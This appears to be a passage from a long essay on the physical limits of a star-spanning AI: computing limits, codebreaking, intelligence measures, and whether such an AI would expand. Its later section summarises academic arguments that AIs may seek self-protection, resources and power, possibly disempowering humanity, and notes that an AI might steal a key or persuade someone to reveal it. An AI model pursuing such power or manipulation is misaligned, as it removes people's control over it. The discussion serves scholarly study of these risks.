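In 2020 NASA's New Horizons probe, then about 7 billion km away, photographed two nearby stars that appeared in visibly different positions than they do from Earth. The European satellite Gaia measures the parallax of bright stars to about 20 microarcseconds. With observing points 1 AU apart, that precision gives distances to within 10 per cent out to about 16,000 light-years. With telescopes ten light-years apart, it would in principle do so out to ten billion light-years, where the calculation would have to include the expansion of the universe.

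A probe close to its target needs very little equipment. A one-metre telescope 600 km above a planet shows detail of 0.6 m, the same as the array 1 AU wide, and receives plenty of light. The probe can also sample air and soil, or look under clouds. But it has to stop at the planet, because a probe passing at 0.2c spends only about five seconds within 150,000 km.

Interferometry gains almost nothing from placing telescopes light-years apart. Telescopes separated by ten light-years could in theory show detail a micrometre wide on a planet ten light-years away, but collecting 100 photons a day from each square micrometre would take 1.5 × 10^23 m² of mirror, more than the area of three full Dyson swarms at Mercury's distance from the Sun.

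### Every part sees the past

An observer's past light cone is the set of all events from which light, or anything slower, could have reached the observer by now. Nothing outside it can affect what the observer sees, so a telescope can't reveal a distant event any sooner than a light-speed message from there could arrive. The Event Horizon Telescope's pictures of the black hole M87\* show it as it was about 55 million years ago, and a bigger telescope would show the same moment in more detail.

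More sensors don't widen this cone for any part of the AI. Suppose part A is at the Sun, part B is ten light-years away, and a star explodes six light-years from B and eight from A. A sees the explosion after eight years. B sees it after six, but its report takes ten more to reach A and arrives in year 16. A relayed report can never beat the direct light, because going through B is never shorter than the straight line:

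distance from event to B + distance from B to A ≥ distance from event to A

B's report can still be much more detailed. It can also cover something A missed, since light that has already passed the Sun may not have reached B yet. Together, A and B have more recent information than either has alone, but no part can see the whole region as it is now.

### More input than a mind can use

Even a mind with excellent sensors may use very little of what they collect. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human senses take in about 10^9 bits per second, while human behaviour runs at about 10. For the senses, they multiply the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye by about 270 bits per second each, which gives 1.6 billion. For behaviour, one of their examples is a fast typist:

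2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

A character counts as only one bit because English is predictable. A champion who memorised a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded took in about 12 bits per second, so typing speed isn't the only limit. Zheng and Meister call the gap of about 100 million to one unexplained.

Both numbers depend on what is counted as input and output. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), its neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei found the result for conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including unconscious activity such as walking could give much higher rates. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure of 10 bits per second contested and cites estimates of about 10^7 bits per second for vision. Even with that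 lower input and an output of 50 bits per second, the ratio would be 200,000 to one.

The human limit needn't apply to an AI. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and a machine might be able to. He and Zheng also expect machines to work much faster than people. But their estimate does show that how fast a mind receives data is a poor guide to how fast it uses that data. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) makes a similar point about brain implants, where extra channels can reduce errors without speeding up a person's decisions to the same extent.

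At three bits per square metre, the daily picture of the planet ten light-years away would supply about 4.4 billion bits per second, over four times Zheng and Meister's figure for the human senses. A much coarser picture might be enough to show whether the planet has forests, which is one bit of information.

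## How much more a mind could work out, and whether that could be measured

An AI has to compute to learn anything from what its telescopes collect, and computing takes energy, time and memory and gives off heat. Physics sets a limit on each, so we can estimate how much computing a star could power and then ask what the AI could do with it.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer has to give off heat whenever it erases information. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 without checking which. Two possible states have become one. The basic laws of physics never merge states like this, so the difference must survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby atoms, which is heat. The least energy this takes is the Landauer limit:

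energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 J per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the limit is 2.87 × 10^-21 J. The Sun's whole output would therefore pay for:

3.8 × 10^26 ÷ (2.87 × 10^-21) ≈ 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second

Present chips are far from this limit. Reilly and Lloyd (2025) estimate in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* that a modern transistor uses about 10^-16 J per operation, some 35,000 times the limit. Closing that gap would give about 15 doublings in operations per joule.

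The limit also affects Kurzweil's timetable, in which computing in the solar system grows to 10^80 calculations per second in 200 years. If each calculation erased one bit at 300 K, the machines would use all the Sun's light at about 10^47 calculations per second. At his rate of growth, they would reach that level in 90 years. Further growth would then require more energy or a way to compute without erasing bits.

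### The fastest and fullest computer

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how fast a computer can work with a given amount of energy. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels, each of which oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. To turn a 0 into a 1, these oscillations have to get far enough out of step for the new state to be completely distinguishable from the old one. *Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short proof that this takes at least h ÷ 4E, so:

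operations per second ≤ 4 × E ÷ h

E is the computer's average energy above its lowest possible level, and h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.

Memory has a limit too. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold only a finite amount of information:

bits ≤ 2π × E × R ÷ (ħ × c × ln 2), where ħ = h ÷ 2π

For matter at rest, this limit is about 2.6 × 10^43 bits multiplied by the mass in kilograms and the radius in metres. A one-kilogram, one-litre ball could hold at most 1.6 × 10^42 bits, and Sandberg estimates that a single proton could hold at most about 44.

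*Ultimate physical limits to computation* calculates the most that a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could do. Lloyd assumes the computer turns its entire mass into usable energy, 9 × 10^16 J, which gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Kurzweil's upper limit for the solar system uses about the same figure per kilogram. For memory, Lloyd treats the computer as a box of radiation and gets 2.13 × 10^31 bits, far below Bekenstein's bound. The table compares this computer with two other ways of using the same kilogram.

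| One-kilogram computer | Operations per second | Memory in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One litre, all mass turned into energy | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2.1 × 10^31 |
| Compressed into a black hole | 5.4 × 10^50 | 3.8 × 10^16 |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atomic nucleus | 10^40 | 10^25 |

The one-litre version would be a plasma at 590 million K, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. The black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, and nobody knows whether its radiation would contain a readable answer. Only the version in the last row could stay solid, and even that would be hard to use, because reading 10^23 bits one after another at 10^12 bits per second takes more than 3,000 years.

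Lloyd also estimates that, to correct its errors, the explosive one-kilogram computer would have to take in and give off 4.04 × 10^26 W, slightly more than the Sun's whole output, even if it made only one error in ten billion operations. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues for lower speed limits, by a factor of about a thousand if the computer does many operations at once and a billion if it does them one at a time.

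### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erased information could in principle avoid it. Adding 2 and 3 to get 5 loses information, because 1 and 4 give the same total. If the computer also keeps one of the two numbers, it can work out the other and run the step backwards. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett (a different Bennett from the one with the size limit on conscious moments) showed that any calculation can be done this way. The computer records every step, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs in reverse to clear the record.

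Running in reverse takes time and memory, however. In *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) consider a machine short of both. Clearing its memory reversibly takes extra steps, and at any practical speed each step gives off a little heat, so at some point erasing the memory gives off less. For a calculation in which each step depends only on the one before, they prove that repeating a fully reversible stretch followed by one erasure is a nearly ideal schedule for long runs.

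Errors also limit the savings. Correcting a mistake means replacing several possible wrong states with the right one, which is a form of erasure. If a fraction ε of operations go wrong, Reilly and Lloyd's formula gives a cost of roughly:

bits to erase per operation ≈ ε × log₂(1 ÷ ε)

With one error in ten billion operations, the computer would have to erase 3.3 × 10^-9 bits per operation. The Sun's output could then sustain about 4 × 10^55 operations per second at 300 K, 300 million times as many as if each operation erased one bit. The total energy needed would still grow in proportion to the length of the calculation.

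Cooling a computer reduces the errors caused by heat. Sandberg gives the chance that heat flips a bit as roughly e^(−E ÷ kT), where E is the energy barrier holding the bit in its state. With a barrier of 10^-19 J, typical of a molecular bond, this is about 3 × 10^-11 at 300 K and 10^-21 at 150 K. But cosmic rays and software bugs cause errors at any temperature. Observations also take up memory or energy, because a computer can't undo an unpredictable event in the outside world, so it must either keep the record forever or spend energy erasing it.

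### Heat against delay

A computer's volume grows faster than its surface, so a larger one has more trouble losing heat. Suppose a sphere produces P watts per cubic metre and cools only by radiating from its surface at temperature T:

(4/3) × π × R³ × P = 4 × π × R² × σ × T⁴

R = 3 × σ × T⁴ ÷ P

The constant σ in the formula for how much heat Mercury can radiate is 5.67 × 10^-8. Sandberg's *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* applies this formula at 3,600 K, above which ordinary matter melts. The last column gives the result at room temperature.

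| Computer | Heat per cubic metre | Largest radius at 3,600 K | Largest radius at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor chips packed solid | 100 million W | 29 cm | 0.014 mm |
| Quantum-dot logic, a proposed kind of circuit | 61,787 W | 470 m | 2 cm |
| As much heat as a human brain | 14,300 W | 2 km | 10 cm |
| Quantum-dot logic at 3 per cent of full speed | 62 W | 470 km | 22 m |

Slowing the quantum-dot circuits to about 3 per cent of full speed cuts their heat a thousandfold, so the sphere can be a thousand times as wide. The larger sphere holds a billion times as many circuits and performs about 32 million times as many operations per second. But its whole-mind cycle lengthens from about 6 microseconds to 6 milliseconds. Although each circuit step is slower, the cycle still takes about 32 times as many steps.

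Spreading a computer out therefore makes it easier to cool but lengthens the delay in signals between its parts. Pumped coolant helps a little. Sandberg calculates that the slowed circuits could fill 86 per cent of a sphere with a radius of one kilometre, leaving the rest for pipes, but if the circuits ran at full speed, pipes would fill almost the whole sphere. Large radiators outside the sphere would help more.

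Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, finds how the speed of a computer that has to keep running grows with its size. Doubling the radius gives eight times the volume, but an ordinary computer becomes only four times as fast because all its energy and heat must pass through its surface. A reversible computer's speed grows with R^2.5, where R is the radius, so doubling the radius makes it about 5.7 times as fast. Both rules change for computers so massive that their own gravity starts to matter.

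### A computer around a star

For a Dyson swarm, the radiating surface is the swarm itself. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculates the most erasures per second that an ideal one could perform:

r = (4/3) × L ÷ (k × T × ln 2) × (1 − T ÷ T\*)

L is the star's output, T the temperature of the swarm's outer surface and T\* the temperature of the star. The last bracket is the share of the starlight that an ideal engine could use. The factor of 4/3 appears because radiation carries away a third more entropy (disorder) per joule than in the simple Landauer calculation. At 300 K the formula gives 1.7 × 10^47 erasures per second for the Sun, close to the simpler estimate.

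The table applies it to complete shells that radiate only outwards.

| Surface temperature | Radius | Area, compared with the 300 K shell | Erasures per second | Whole-mind cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 AU | 0.008 | 4.4 × 10^46 | 5 minutes |
| 300 K | 1.7 AU | 1 | 1.7 × 10^47 | 57 minutes |
| 100 K | 15 AU | 81 | 5.2 × 10^47 | 8.5 hours |
| 30 K | 171 AU | 10,000 | 1.8 × 10^48 | 4 days |
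| 10 K | 1,540 AU | 810,000 | 5.3 × 10^48 | 36 days |

A colder shell can do more computing with the same sunlight, but it needs so much material that Wright expects builders to prefer warm ones. Doubling the mass of a large shell adds only about 20 per cent to its computing. Even at 10 grams per square metre, a 10 K shell would weigh as much as three and a half Jupiters.

Wright also finds no advantage in the nested shells of a Matrioshka brain. In his formula, a shell's computing is proportional to the difference between 1/T for the radiation it gives off and 1/T for the radiation it receives. If the inner shell is at T₁ and the outer at T₂, the two together give:

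(1/T₁ − 1/T\*) + (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = 1/T₂ − 1/T\*

The inner shell's temperature cancels out, so the outer shell alone could do just as much computation. Wright says nesting shells might still be worthwhile for computers that use far more energy than the Landauer limit, as all current ones do.

Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, accepts Wright's calculations but disputes that mass is the main constraint. A long-lived civilization might care more about computing per joule, and a computer at 10 K can erase 30 times as many bits per joule as one at 300 K. He suggests looking for computers scattered between about 100 and 3,000 AU from Sun-like stars, built from the small icy bodies there and using only a tiny part of the starlight. Garrett says nobody can settle in advance whether energy or mass would matter more. But an AI with only two centuries has little time to gather material, so Wright's warm,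 compact design suits it better.

Sandberg and two colleagues have suggested waiting even longer, with a civilization staying dormant until the universe is much colder and each joule is enough for up to 10^30 times as many erasures. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that erasure requires unused order, such as the difference between a hot object and a cold one. One bit of that order erases one bit of error, no matter when it is used. They conclude that waiting gains nothing until a civilization has used up all such order within its reach. In any case, the background temperature of space will fall by only about one part in 70 million over the next 200 years.

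### Guessing a key

Codebreaking gives an idea of what this budget buys. An encryption key of n bits has 2^n possible values, and someone who knows no weakness in the cipher has to try them one by one. Suppose each guess costs one erasure, far less than any ordinary computer would need. In 200 years, or 6.3 × 10^9 seconds, the Sun's output at 300 K pays for:

1.3 × 10^47 × 6.3 × 10^9 ≈ 8 × 10^56 ≈ 2^189 guesses

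Trying every 128-bit key would take about three billionths of a second, but trying every 256-bit key would take about 3 × 10^22 years, or two trillion times the present age of the universe.

| Energy supply | Guesses it pays for at 300 K |
|---|---|
| The Sun for 200 years | 2^189 |
| The Sun and 100 more like it for 200 years | 2^196 |
| 17,000 stars like the Sun for 200 years | 2^203 |
| The Sun's entire mass turned into energy | 2^225 |
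| Needed to try every 256-bit key | 2^256 |

A hundred more suns would add less than seven bits to the length of key the AI could search, because each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. The 17,000 stars are roughly all those within 100 light-years, and the table generously assumes that the AI gets their full output from the first day. A reversible computer that used a billionth of the energy per guess would add 30 bits, which still isn't enough for the 256-bit key, even with all those stars.

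Quantum computers can search faster with Grover's algorithm, which Lov Grover published in 1996. It finds one item among N in about 0.8 × √N steps, or 2.7 × 10^38 steps for a 256-bit key. If each step erased only a few bits, energy would not be an obstacle. But the steps must run in sequence, and at a billion per second one machine would need 8.5 × 10^21 years. Dividing the keys among M machines shortens the search by a factor of only √M. Finishing in 200 years would therefore take about 1.8 × 10^39 machines, and the Sun could supply each with 2 × 10^-13 W.

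Present designs need vastly more power, partly because a quantum computer must correct errors continuously, even while only storing data. *The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (2026) cites estimates of megawatts for a well-designed machine large enough to be useful, and gigawatts for a badly designed one. Still, quantum search leaves an encryption key with a smaller margin of safety than ordinary guessing does. Making each step a million times faster would cut the number of machines needed by a factor of a trillion. Doubling the length of the key would restore the margin.

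### Questions that more computing doesn't answer

Some problems have no general solution on a computer of any size. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, a programmer could use it to write a second program that takes any program's text, checks whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction.

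A bigger mind could still settle more individual cases. Turing's model computers follow a short table of rules. In 2024 an online group of researchers proved that the longest one with five internal states and two symbols can run before stopping is 47,176,870 steps. At least one with six states stops only after more steps than a tower of 15 tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). No computer could run that program to the end, so people know that it stops only because they found a proof.

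Other questions have definite answers but require impossibly precise measurements. In a chaotic system, small errors keep doubling, so:

length of forecast = doubling time × log₂(acceptable error ÷ initial error)

If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, starting with measurements a thousand times more precise than the forecast needed to be would allow a forecast about 20 days ahead. Another 20 days would require measurements a thousand times more precise again. Forecasting the weather on a particular day 200 years away would require an initial error of less than one part in 10^10,000. In the real atmosphere, errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, so even near-perfect measurements may not extend detailed forecasts far beyond two weeks.

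The planets are easier to predict. The astronomer Jacques Laskar found that a 15 m error in the Earth's position grows to 150 m in ten million years and to 150 million km in 100 million years. Such an error hardly matters for a 200-year plan. A mind can also forecast averages, such as the climate, or change a chaotic system instead of predicting it. For example, a spacecraft stays on course because its controllers keep correcting small errors.

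Experiments take time as well. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a job helps only as much as the rest allows. If a fraction p of the work runs s times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a research project takes nine years of thinking and one year of growing plants. A mind that thinks a million times faster does the thinking in about five minutes, but the plants still take a year to grow, so the whole project goes only ten times faster. The AI could run thousands of such experiments at once, but if each depends on the result of the last, only 200 fit into two centuries.

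Amdahl's law also applies inside a computer when some steps must wait for others. Lloyd calculates that even in his one-litre computer, each bit could flip about 10^10 times while a signal crosses it. He recommends small computers for calculations that go one step at a time and larger ones for work that divides easily. Adding a second star helps only with work that divides easily, and only if the parts can wait years for each other's results.

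### Better methods

Someone who expects a superintelligence to achieve far more can object that brute force is the wrong comparison. Most advances in computing and mathematics come from better methods, and a good method can solve problems that brute force could not solve with the energy of any number of stars. In 2006, for example, mathematicians found the shortest round trip through 85,900 points in a microchip layout and proved that no other was shorter. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits, so all the energy in the Sun would not have been enough to check them one by one. The mathematicians used geometry to rule out huge groups of routes at once.

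This reply is strong wherever a problem has structure that nobody has fully exploited. Ciphers may be among these problems, since nobody has proved that the ones in common use have no weakness, and quantum computers have a known shortcut for breaking several widely used public-key systems. An AI might also steal the key or persuade someone to reveal it. The 256-bit result limits only guessing, so it doesn't rule out these other approaches.

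The reply fails where someone has proved that no better method exists. Turing's proof covers every program, including those a superintelligence might write. Mathematicians have also proved that even a quantum computer can't search items with no pattern substantially faster than Grover's algorithm does. The reply partly works for chaos and slow experiments. A clever mind could choose more informative experiments or replace some with simulations, but it would still need observations to check the simulations.

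Where better methods help, they may not require an interstellar computer. Finding the route through the microchip layout took ordinary computers and years of work on the mathematics. A larger machine could try more ideas at once and might find good methods sooner, but nobody knows how the number of discoveries grows with computing. If each discovery took twice as much computing as the last, a hundred more suns would add fewer than seven discoveries, as in the key search.

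### What "beyond any unit of measure" could mean

Nothing in physics supports the idea that a mind could be infinite. A machine with finite energy and size has finite speed and memory. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* extends this calculation to the whole universe. Even if all the matter in the universe formed one computer, it could hold only a finite number of bits and perform only a finite number of operations.

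The phrase could also mean that the mind is too capable for existing tests. This already happens. In 2026, METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons longer than 16 hours. Suppose a test has 50 questions of equal difficulty. A system that gets one in 100 wrong has a 61 per cent chance of a perfect score, and a system that gets one in 10,000 wrong has a 99.5 per cent chance. If both score 50 out of 50, the test is too easy to show that one makes a hundred times as many mistakes as the other.

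Harder questions would separate them, and people can set questions they can't answer themselves. Someone can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, which are hard to find but take a moment to check. Systems can also compete with each other. In the Elo system, which chess players use, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect this share of the points:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

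In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91 per cent. If each of 100 successive versions of an AI led the one before by 400 points, the last would be 40,000 points ahead of the original. No person could follow its games, but the rating would still have a clear meaning. However, it would only measure skill at that game, and many useful abilities are harder to test because people can't easily check the answers.

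The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a much more general measure in 2007, which they called universal intelligence. It gives an agent a score in every environment that a computer program could simulate, and simpler environments count for more:

universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's average success in an environment, from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Take a toy version with just three environments, of 1, 2 and 3 bits. An agent that scores 1, 0.8 and 0.4 in them gets:

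½ × 1 + ¼ × 0.8 + ⅛ × 0.4 = 0.75

The highest possible score here is 0.875. In the full version, the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1, however large it is. An environment whose shortest description takes 100 bits has a weight of about 8 × 10^-31. An agent could therefore be far better than its rivals at some complicated task and barely raise its score.

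Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can find K, the length of an environment's shortest description, in every case. A shorter description might exist, but checking would mean running every shorter program, and some of those may never stop. Researchers can only approximate the score by testing an agent in a sample of environments. The weights also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions, so two researchers using different languages could rank the same agents differently. Under this definition, a superintelligence would have a bounded but uncomputable score, as much simpler agents do.

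Finally, the phrase could mean that no single number describes what the mind can do. This is the most plausible reading, but it applies to ordinary minds too. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) compare living things and machines along several dimensions. Their space for systems without brains has one axis each for spatial, computational and developmental complexity. They note that it "is not metric", so it shows how systems compare without giving exact distances between them.

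Counting operations doesn't measure how much a mind can work out. Reilly and Lloyd treat every chemical bond that forms or breaks in a person's cells as an operation, and get 10^20 to 10^22 per second, about as many as all the world's electronic computers perform. Most of these cellular operations keep the body alive and have nothing to do with thinking. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring efficiency in bits per joule, but explicitly doesn't offer a universal score. According to the paper, comparisons make sense only when everyone counts energy and information the same way.

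Even when each ability can be measured well, the overall ranking of two AIs can depend on what people want them to do. Suppose one AI fits in a single building and another is spread over two stars. On a scale of 0 to 100, the first scores 90 for speed of response and 40 for capacity, meaning how much it can store and process, while the second scores 30 and 80. If both abilities count equally, the first AI ranks higher, by 65 to 55. If capacity counts for 70 per cent, the second ranks higher by the same margin.

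## Whether it would choose to spread, and what that would mean for people

An AI that could send machines to other stars would still need a reason to do it. The usual argument is that almost any goal would give it one, because matter and energy are useful for nearly everything.

### Why most goals might favour expansion

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have drives to protect themselves and acquire resources, among others, unless these are "explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental goals, meaning goals pursued as steps towards something else.

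Bostrom applied the thesis to space. If probes can copy themselves, the AI needs only one successful launch to keep expanding, so expansion could be worthwhile even if each new star added little. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use distant resources to defend the planet or to calculate better ways of running it. Even an AI that only wanted to make 32 paperclips might go on gathering resources to recheck its count, if doing so didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

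He also allowed for exceptions. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient technology for it, or one that finds the resources already taken. An AI unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could help a rebellion. Self-copying probes are an example, since copies at another star could become rivals.

### Critics and replies

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that the leading arguments for the third claim fail.

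Part of his case is that language models understand moral instructions well. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave the right reasons. But a good answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent will do over a long task, as the experiments on goal drift showed.

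In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow supposes that we know nothing about a superintelligence's desires and treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. He proves that in a one-off choice between two options, the superintelligence is equally likely to prefer either. When it faces more options or a series of decisions, he finds that it is biased towards leaving less to chance, towards having more choices later and, in many cases, towards keeping its present desires.

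The third bias is easiest to see in a game. Each day for five days, the AI can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. There are five plans, one for each prize, and four of them begin by waiting. If all five are equally likely, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of waiting on the first day. This isn't the same as wanting to survive, because the same bias would favour playing Russian roulette if everyone who survived a round got another choice.

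Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. A reader objected online that more control over the future would help with most randomly chosen goals, so most agents would gather power early. Gallow replied that there is a bias towards power-seeking plans because they are more numerous, but also a bias against them because they leave more to chance. He didn't know which was stronger. Both apply to interstellar probes, which open up many later choices but might fail decades into the journey.

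In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the convergence argument. If one option allows everything that another does and more, an agent loses nothing by choosing it, whatever its goals. But two options often lead to different possibilities, and then nobody can say which gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney concludes that the argument contains some truth but may predict little, except for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An AI that ran most of the solar system's industry would be close to that position, so the argument applies more strongly to the later stages of the interstellar scenario than to present systems.

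Other critics question the strength of the motive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they value people elsewhere at least modestly. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If anything that raises the chance of success even slightly counts, then so do the extra paperclip checks. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals at all. If so, an AI could abandon a long programme of settlement without being irrational.

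As Gallow acknowledges, the random-desire model also has a weakness, because training an AI for a task probably makes it more likely to want that task than something arbitrary. Whether an AI would spread therefore depends heavily on what people train it to do. An agent that wants as many calculations as possible, anywhere and at any time, has a much stronger reason to settle the stars than one that wants a well-run hospital.

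### The case for staying compact

Even an AI that wanted more computing power might prefer to keep its hardware close together. Distant hardware works poorly as part of a fast mind because signals take too long to travel between the parts. For this reason, Keith Henson expected fast minds to live in small, dense communities.

The futurist John Smart went further in 2012 with the transcension hypothesis. He argued that advanced civilizations keep moving their computing into smaller and denser forms until they approach the density of black holes and effectively leave the visible universe. The sky would then look empty because everyone had gone inwards. Smart also saw an advantage in the way gravity slows clocks. For a clock held at distance r from the centre of a black hole whose horizon has radius R:

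clock rate = √(1 − R ÷ r)

At a radius 1 per cent larger than the black hole's horizon, a clock runs about ten times slower than one far away. A mind there would receive 200 years of news in what felt like 20 years, but it would also do only 20 years of thinking. Smart's trend is doubtful too, because denser computers needn't take up less space in total. Transistors have shrunk for decades while data centres have grown. To explain why we see no other civilizations, the hypothesis has to hold for every one of them, since a single one that kept building outwards could be visible.

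The astronomer Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury, who proposed the Matrioshka brain, expected advanced civilizations to move but not to fill the galaxy. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, they argued that a civilization devoted to computing would migrate to the outer parts of the galaxy, where the cold reduces the energy needed to erase a bit. But the outer disc begins thousands of light-years from the Sun, and travelling 5,000 light-years at a fifth of light speed would take 25,000 years. An AI with two centuries could find cold much closer to the Sun, since the 10 K shell in Wright's calculation would be about nine light-days away.

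### Waiting for a colder universe

An AI could also stay where it was and let the universe cool, as in the proposal mentioned earlier by Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. They call the wait aestivation, which means sleeping through a hot season. The gain comes from the background radiation of space, which will cool from about 3 K now to a floor of about 2.7 × 10^-30 K after about 1.4 trillion years:

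3 ÷ (2.7 × 10^-30) ≈ 10^30

By this estimate, the Earth's mass, 5.9 × 10^24 kg, would eventually support more computing than the whole observable universe could now. But Sandberg and colleagues still expected a waiting civilization to expand first, to secure raw materials, and then go dormant.

The reply from Bennett and colleagues, that unused order is worth as much now as later, depends on where a computer can put its waste entropy. It doesn't have to go into the background radiation, because ordinary matter can absorb it too. Take two blocks that each store C joules per kelvin, at temperatures T₁ and T₂. An engine running between them can erase bits until both reach the average temperature T:

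bits erased = C × ln(T² ÷ (T₁ × T₂)) ÷ (k × ln 2)

With C = 1,000 J per kelvin and blocks at 400 K and 100 K, the final temperature is 250 K and the engine can erase 4.7 × 10^25 bits. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in the formula.

Once a civilization has run out of such differences, it has to use the sky itself as its cold side. For a store of matter at temperature T₁ and a sky at temperature T, Bennett and colleagues give:

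bits erased = C × (T₁ ÷ T − 1 − ln(T₁ ÷ T)) ÷ (k × ln 2)

With the store at 300 K, cooling the sky from 3 K to 0.003 K multiplies the result by about 1,060. But a civilization could avoid waiting by building an insulated box around some of the background radiation and using it as another store, and it could repeat this for as long as it had matter to build with. Bennett and colleagues therefore find that a cooling universe adds a reason to take control of matter, including cold, inert matter with no other use. On both sides of the dispute, the civilization expands early.

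### Probes that are not part of the mind

The arguments for compactness are about where an AI should put its mind. The AI could still send out probes to mine, store a backup or watch for rivals, because probes can do these things without taking part in its thinking.

The long wait for results might seem to make this unattractive. Suppose the AI sends the 1,100-tonne fusion craft from the earlier example to the nearest star at 0.2c and allows 50 years for building. The first report arrives after 75.5 years. If the AI discounts the future at a rate δ per year:

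value now = value then × e^(−75.5 × δ)

At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the benefit keeps only 2.3 per cent of its value. But launching the craft takes at least 2 × 10^21 J, and the destination star gives off that much in a few thousandths of a second. If the AI valued energy there as much as energy at home, and the machines could collect all of it, one year's output would be worth more than the launch energy at any discount rate up to about 30 per cent. The real benefit is smaller, because energy at another star is of little use for work at home.

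Safety is a weaker motive within two centuries. A backup on an asteroid or beyond Neptune would survive most disasters that could destroy an AI on Earth, and the Sun will stay stable for billions of years. An AI without rivals also has little reason to hurry. The expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach, but the farthest distance that light leaving today can ever cover is about 16 billion light-years, measured in present distances. It shrinks by about one light-year per year, so a 200-year delay costs:

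share of reachable volume lost ≈ 3 × 200 ÷ (1.6 × 10^10) ≈ 4 × 10^-8

That is about one part in 27 million. Fear that someone else will get there first is a better reason to launch early.

### Looking for others who have spread

Astronomers can look for waste heat from any Dyson swarms other civilizations have built. A swarm absorbs starlight and gives off infrared light, so its star looks too dim in visible light and too bright in infrared.

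The astronomer Jason Wright led the largest search of galaxies, the G-HAT survey, using data from NASA's WISE infrared telescope. Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, searched for partly built swarms around individual stars. Gabriella Contardo and David Hogg searched Sun-like stars for any unexplained infrared light.

| Search | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| G-HAT, 2015 | About 100,000 galaxies | None turns more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat; 50 could turn more than half |
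| Hephaistos, 2022 | About 290 million stars | At most 8 in 10,000 could have a 90 per cent complete swarm at 300 K |
| Hephaistos, 2024 | About 5 million stars | Seven candidates, all red dwarfs |
| Contardo and Hogg, 2024 | About 5 million Sun-like stars | 53 stars with excess infrared light |

Dust can produce the same signal, and so can a distant galaxy behind the star. In 2024 Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion found radio sources close to three of the seven Hephaistos candidates. They suspected dusty background galaxies, of which they expected about 9 × 10^-6 per square arcsecond of sky. Within three arcseconds of five million stars, chance alone would place:

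5,000,000 × π × 3² × (9 × 10^-6) ≈ 1,300 galaxies

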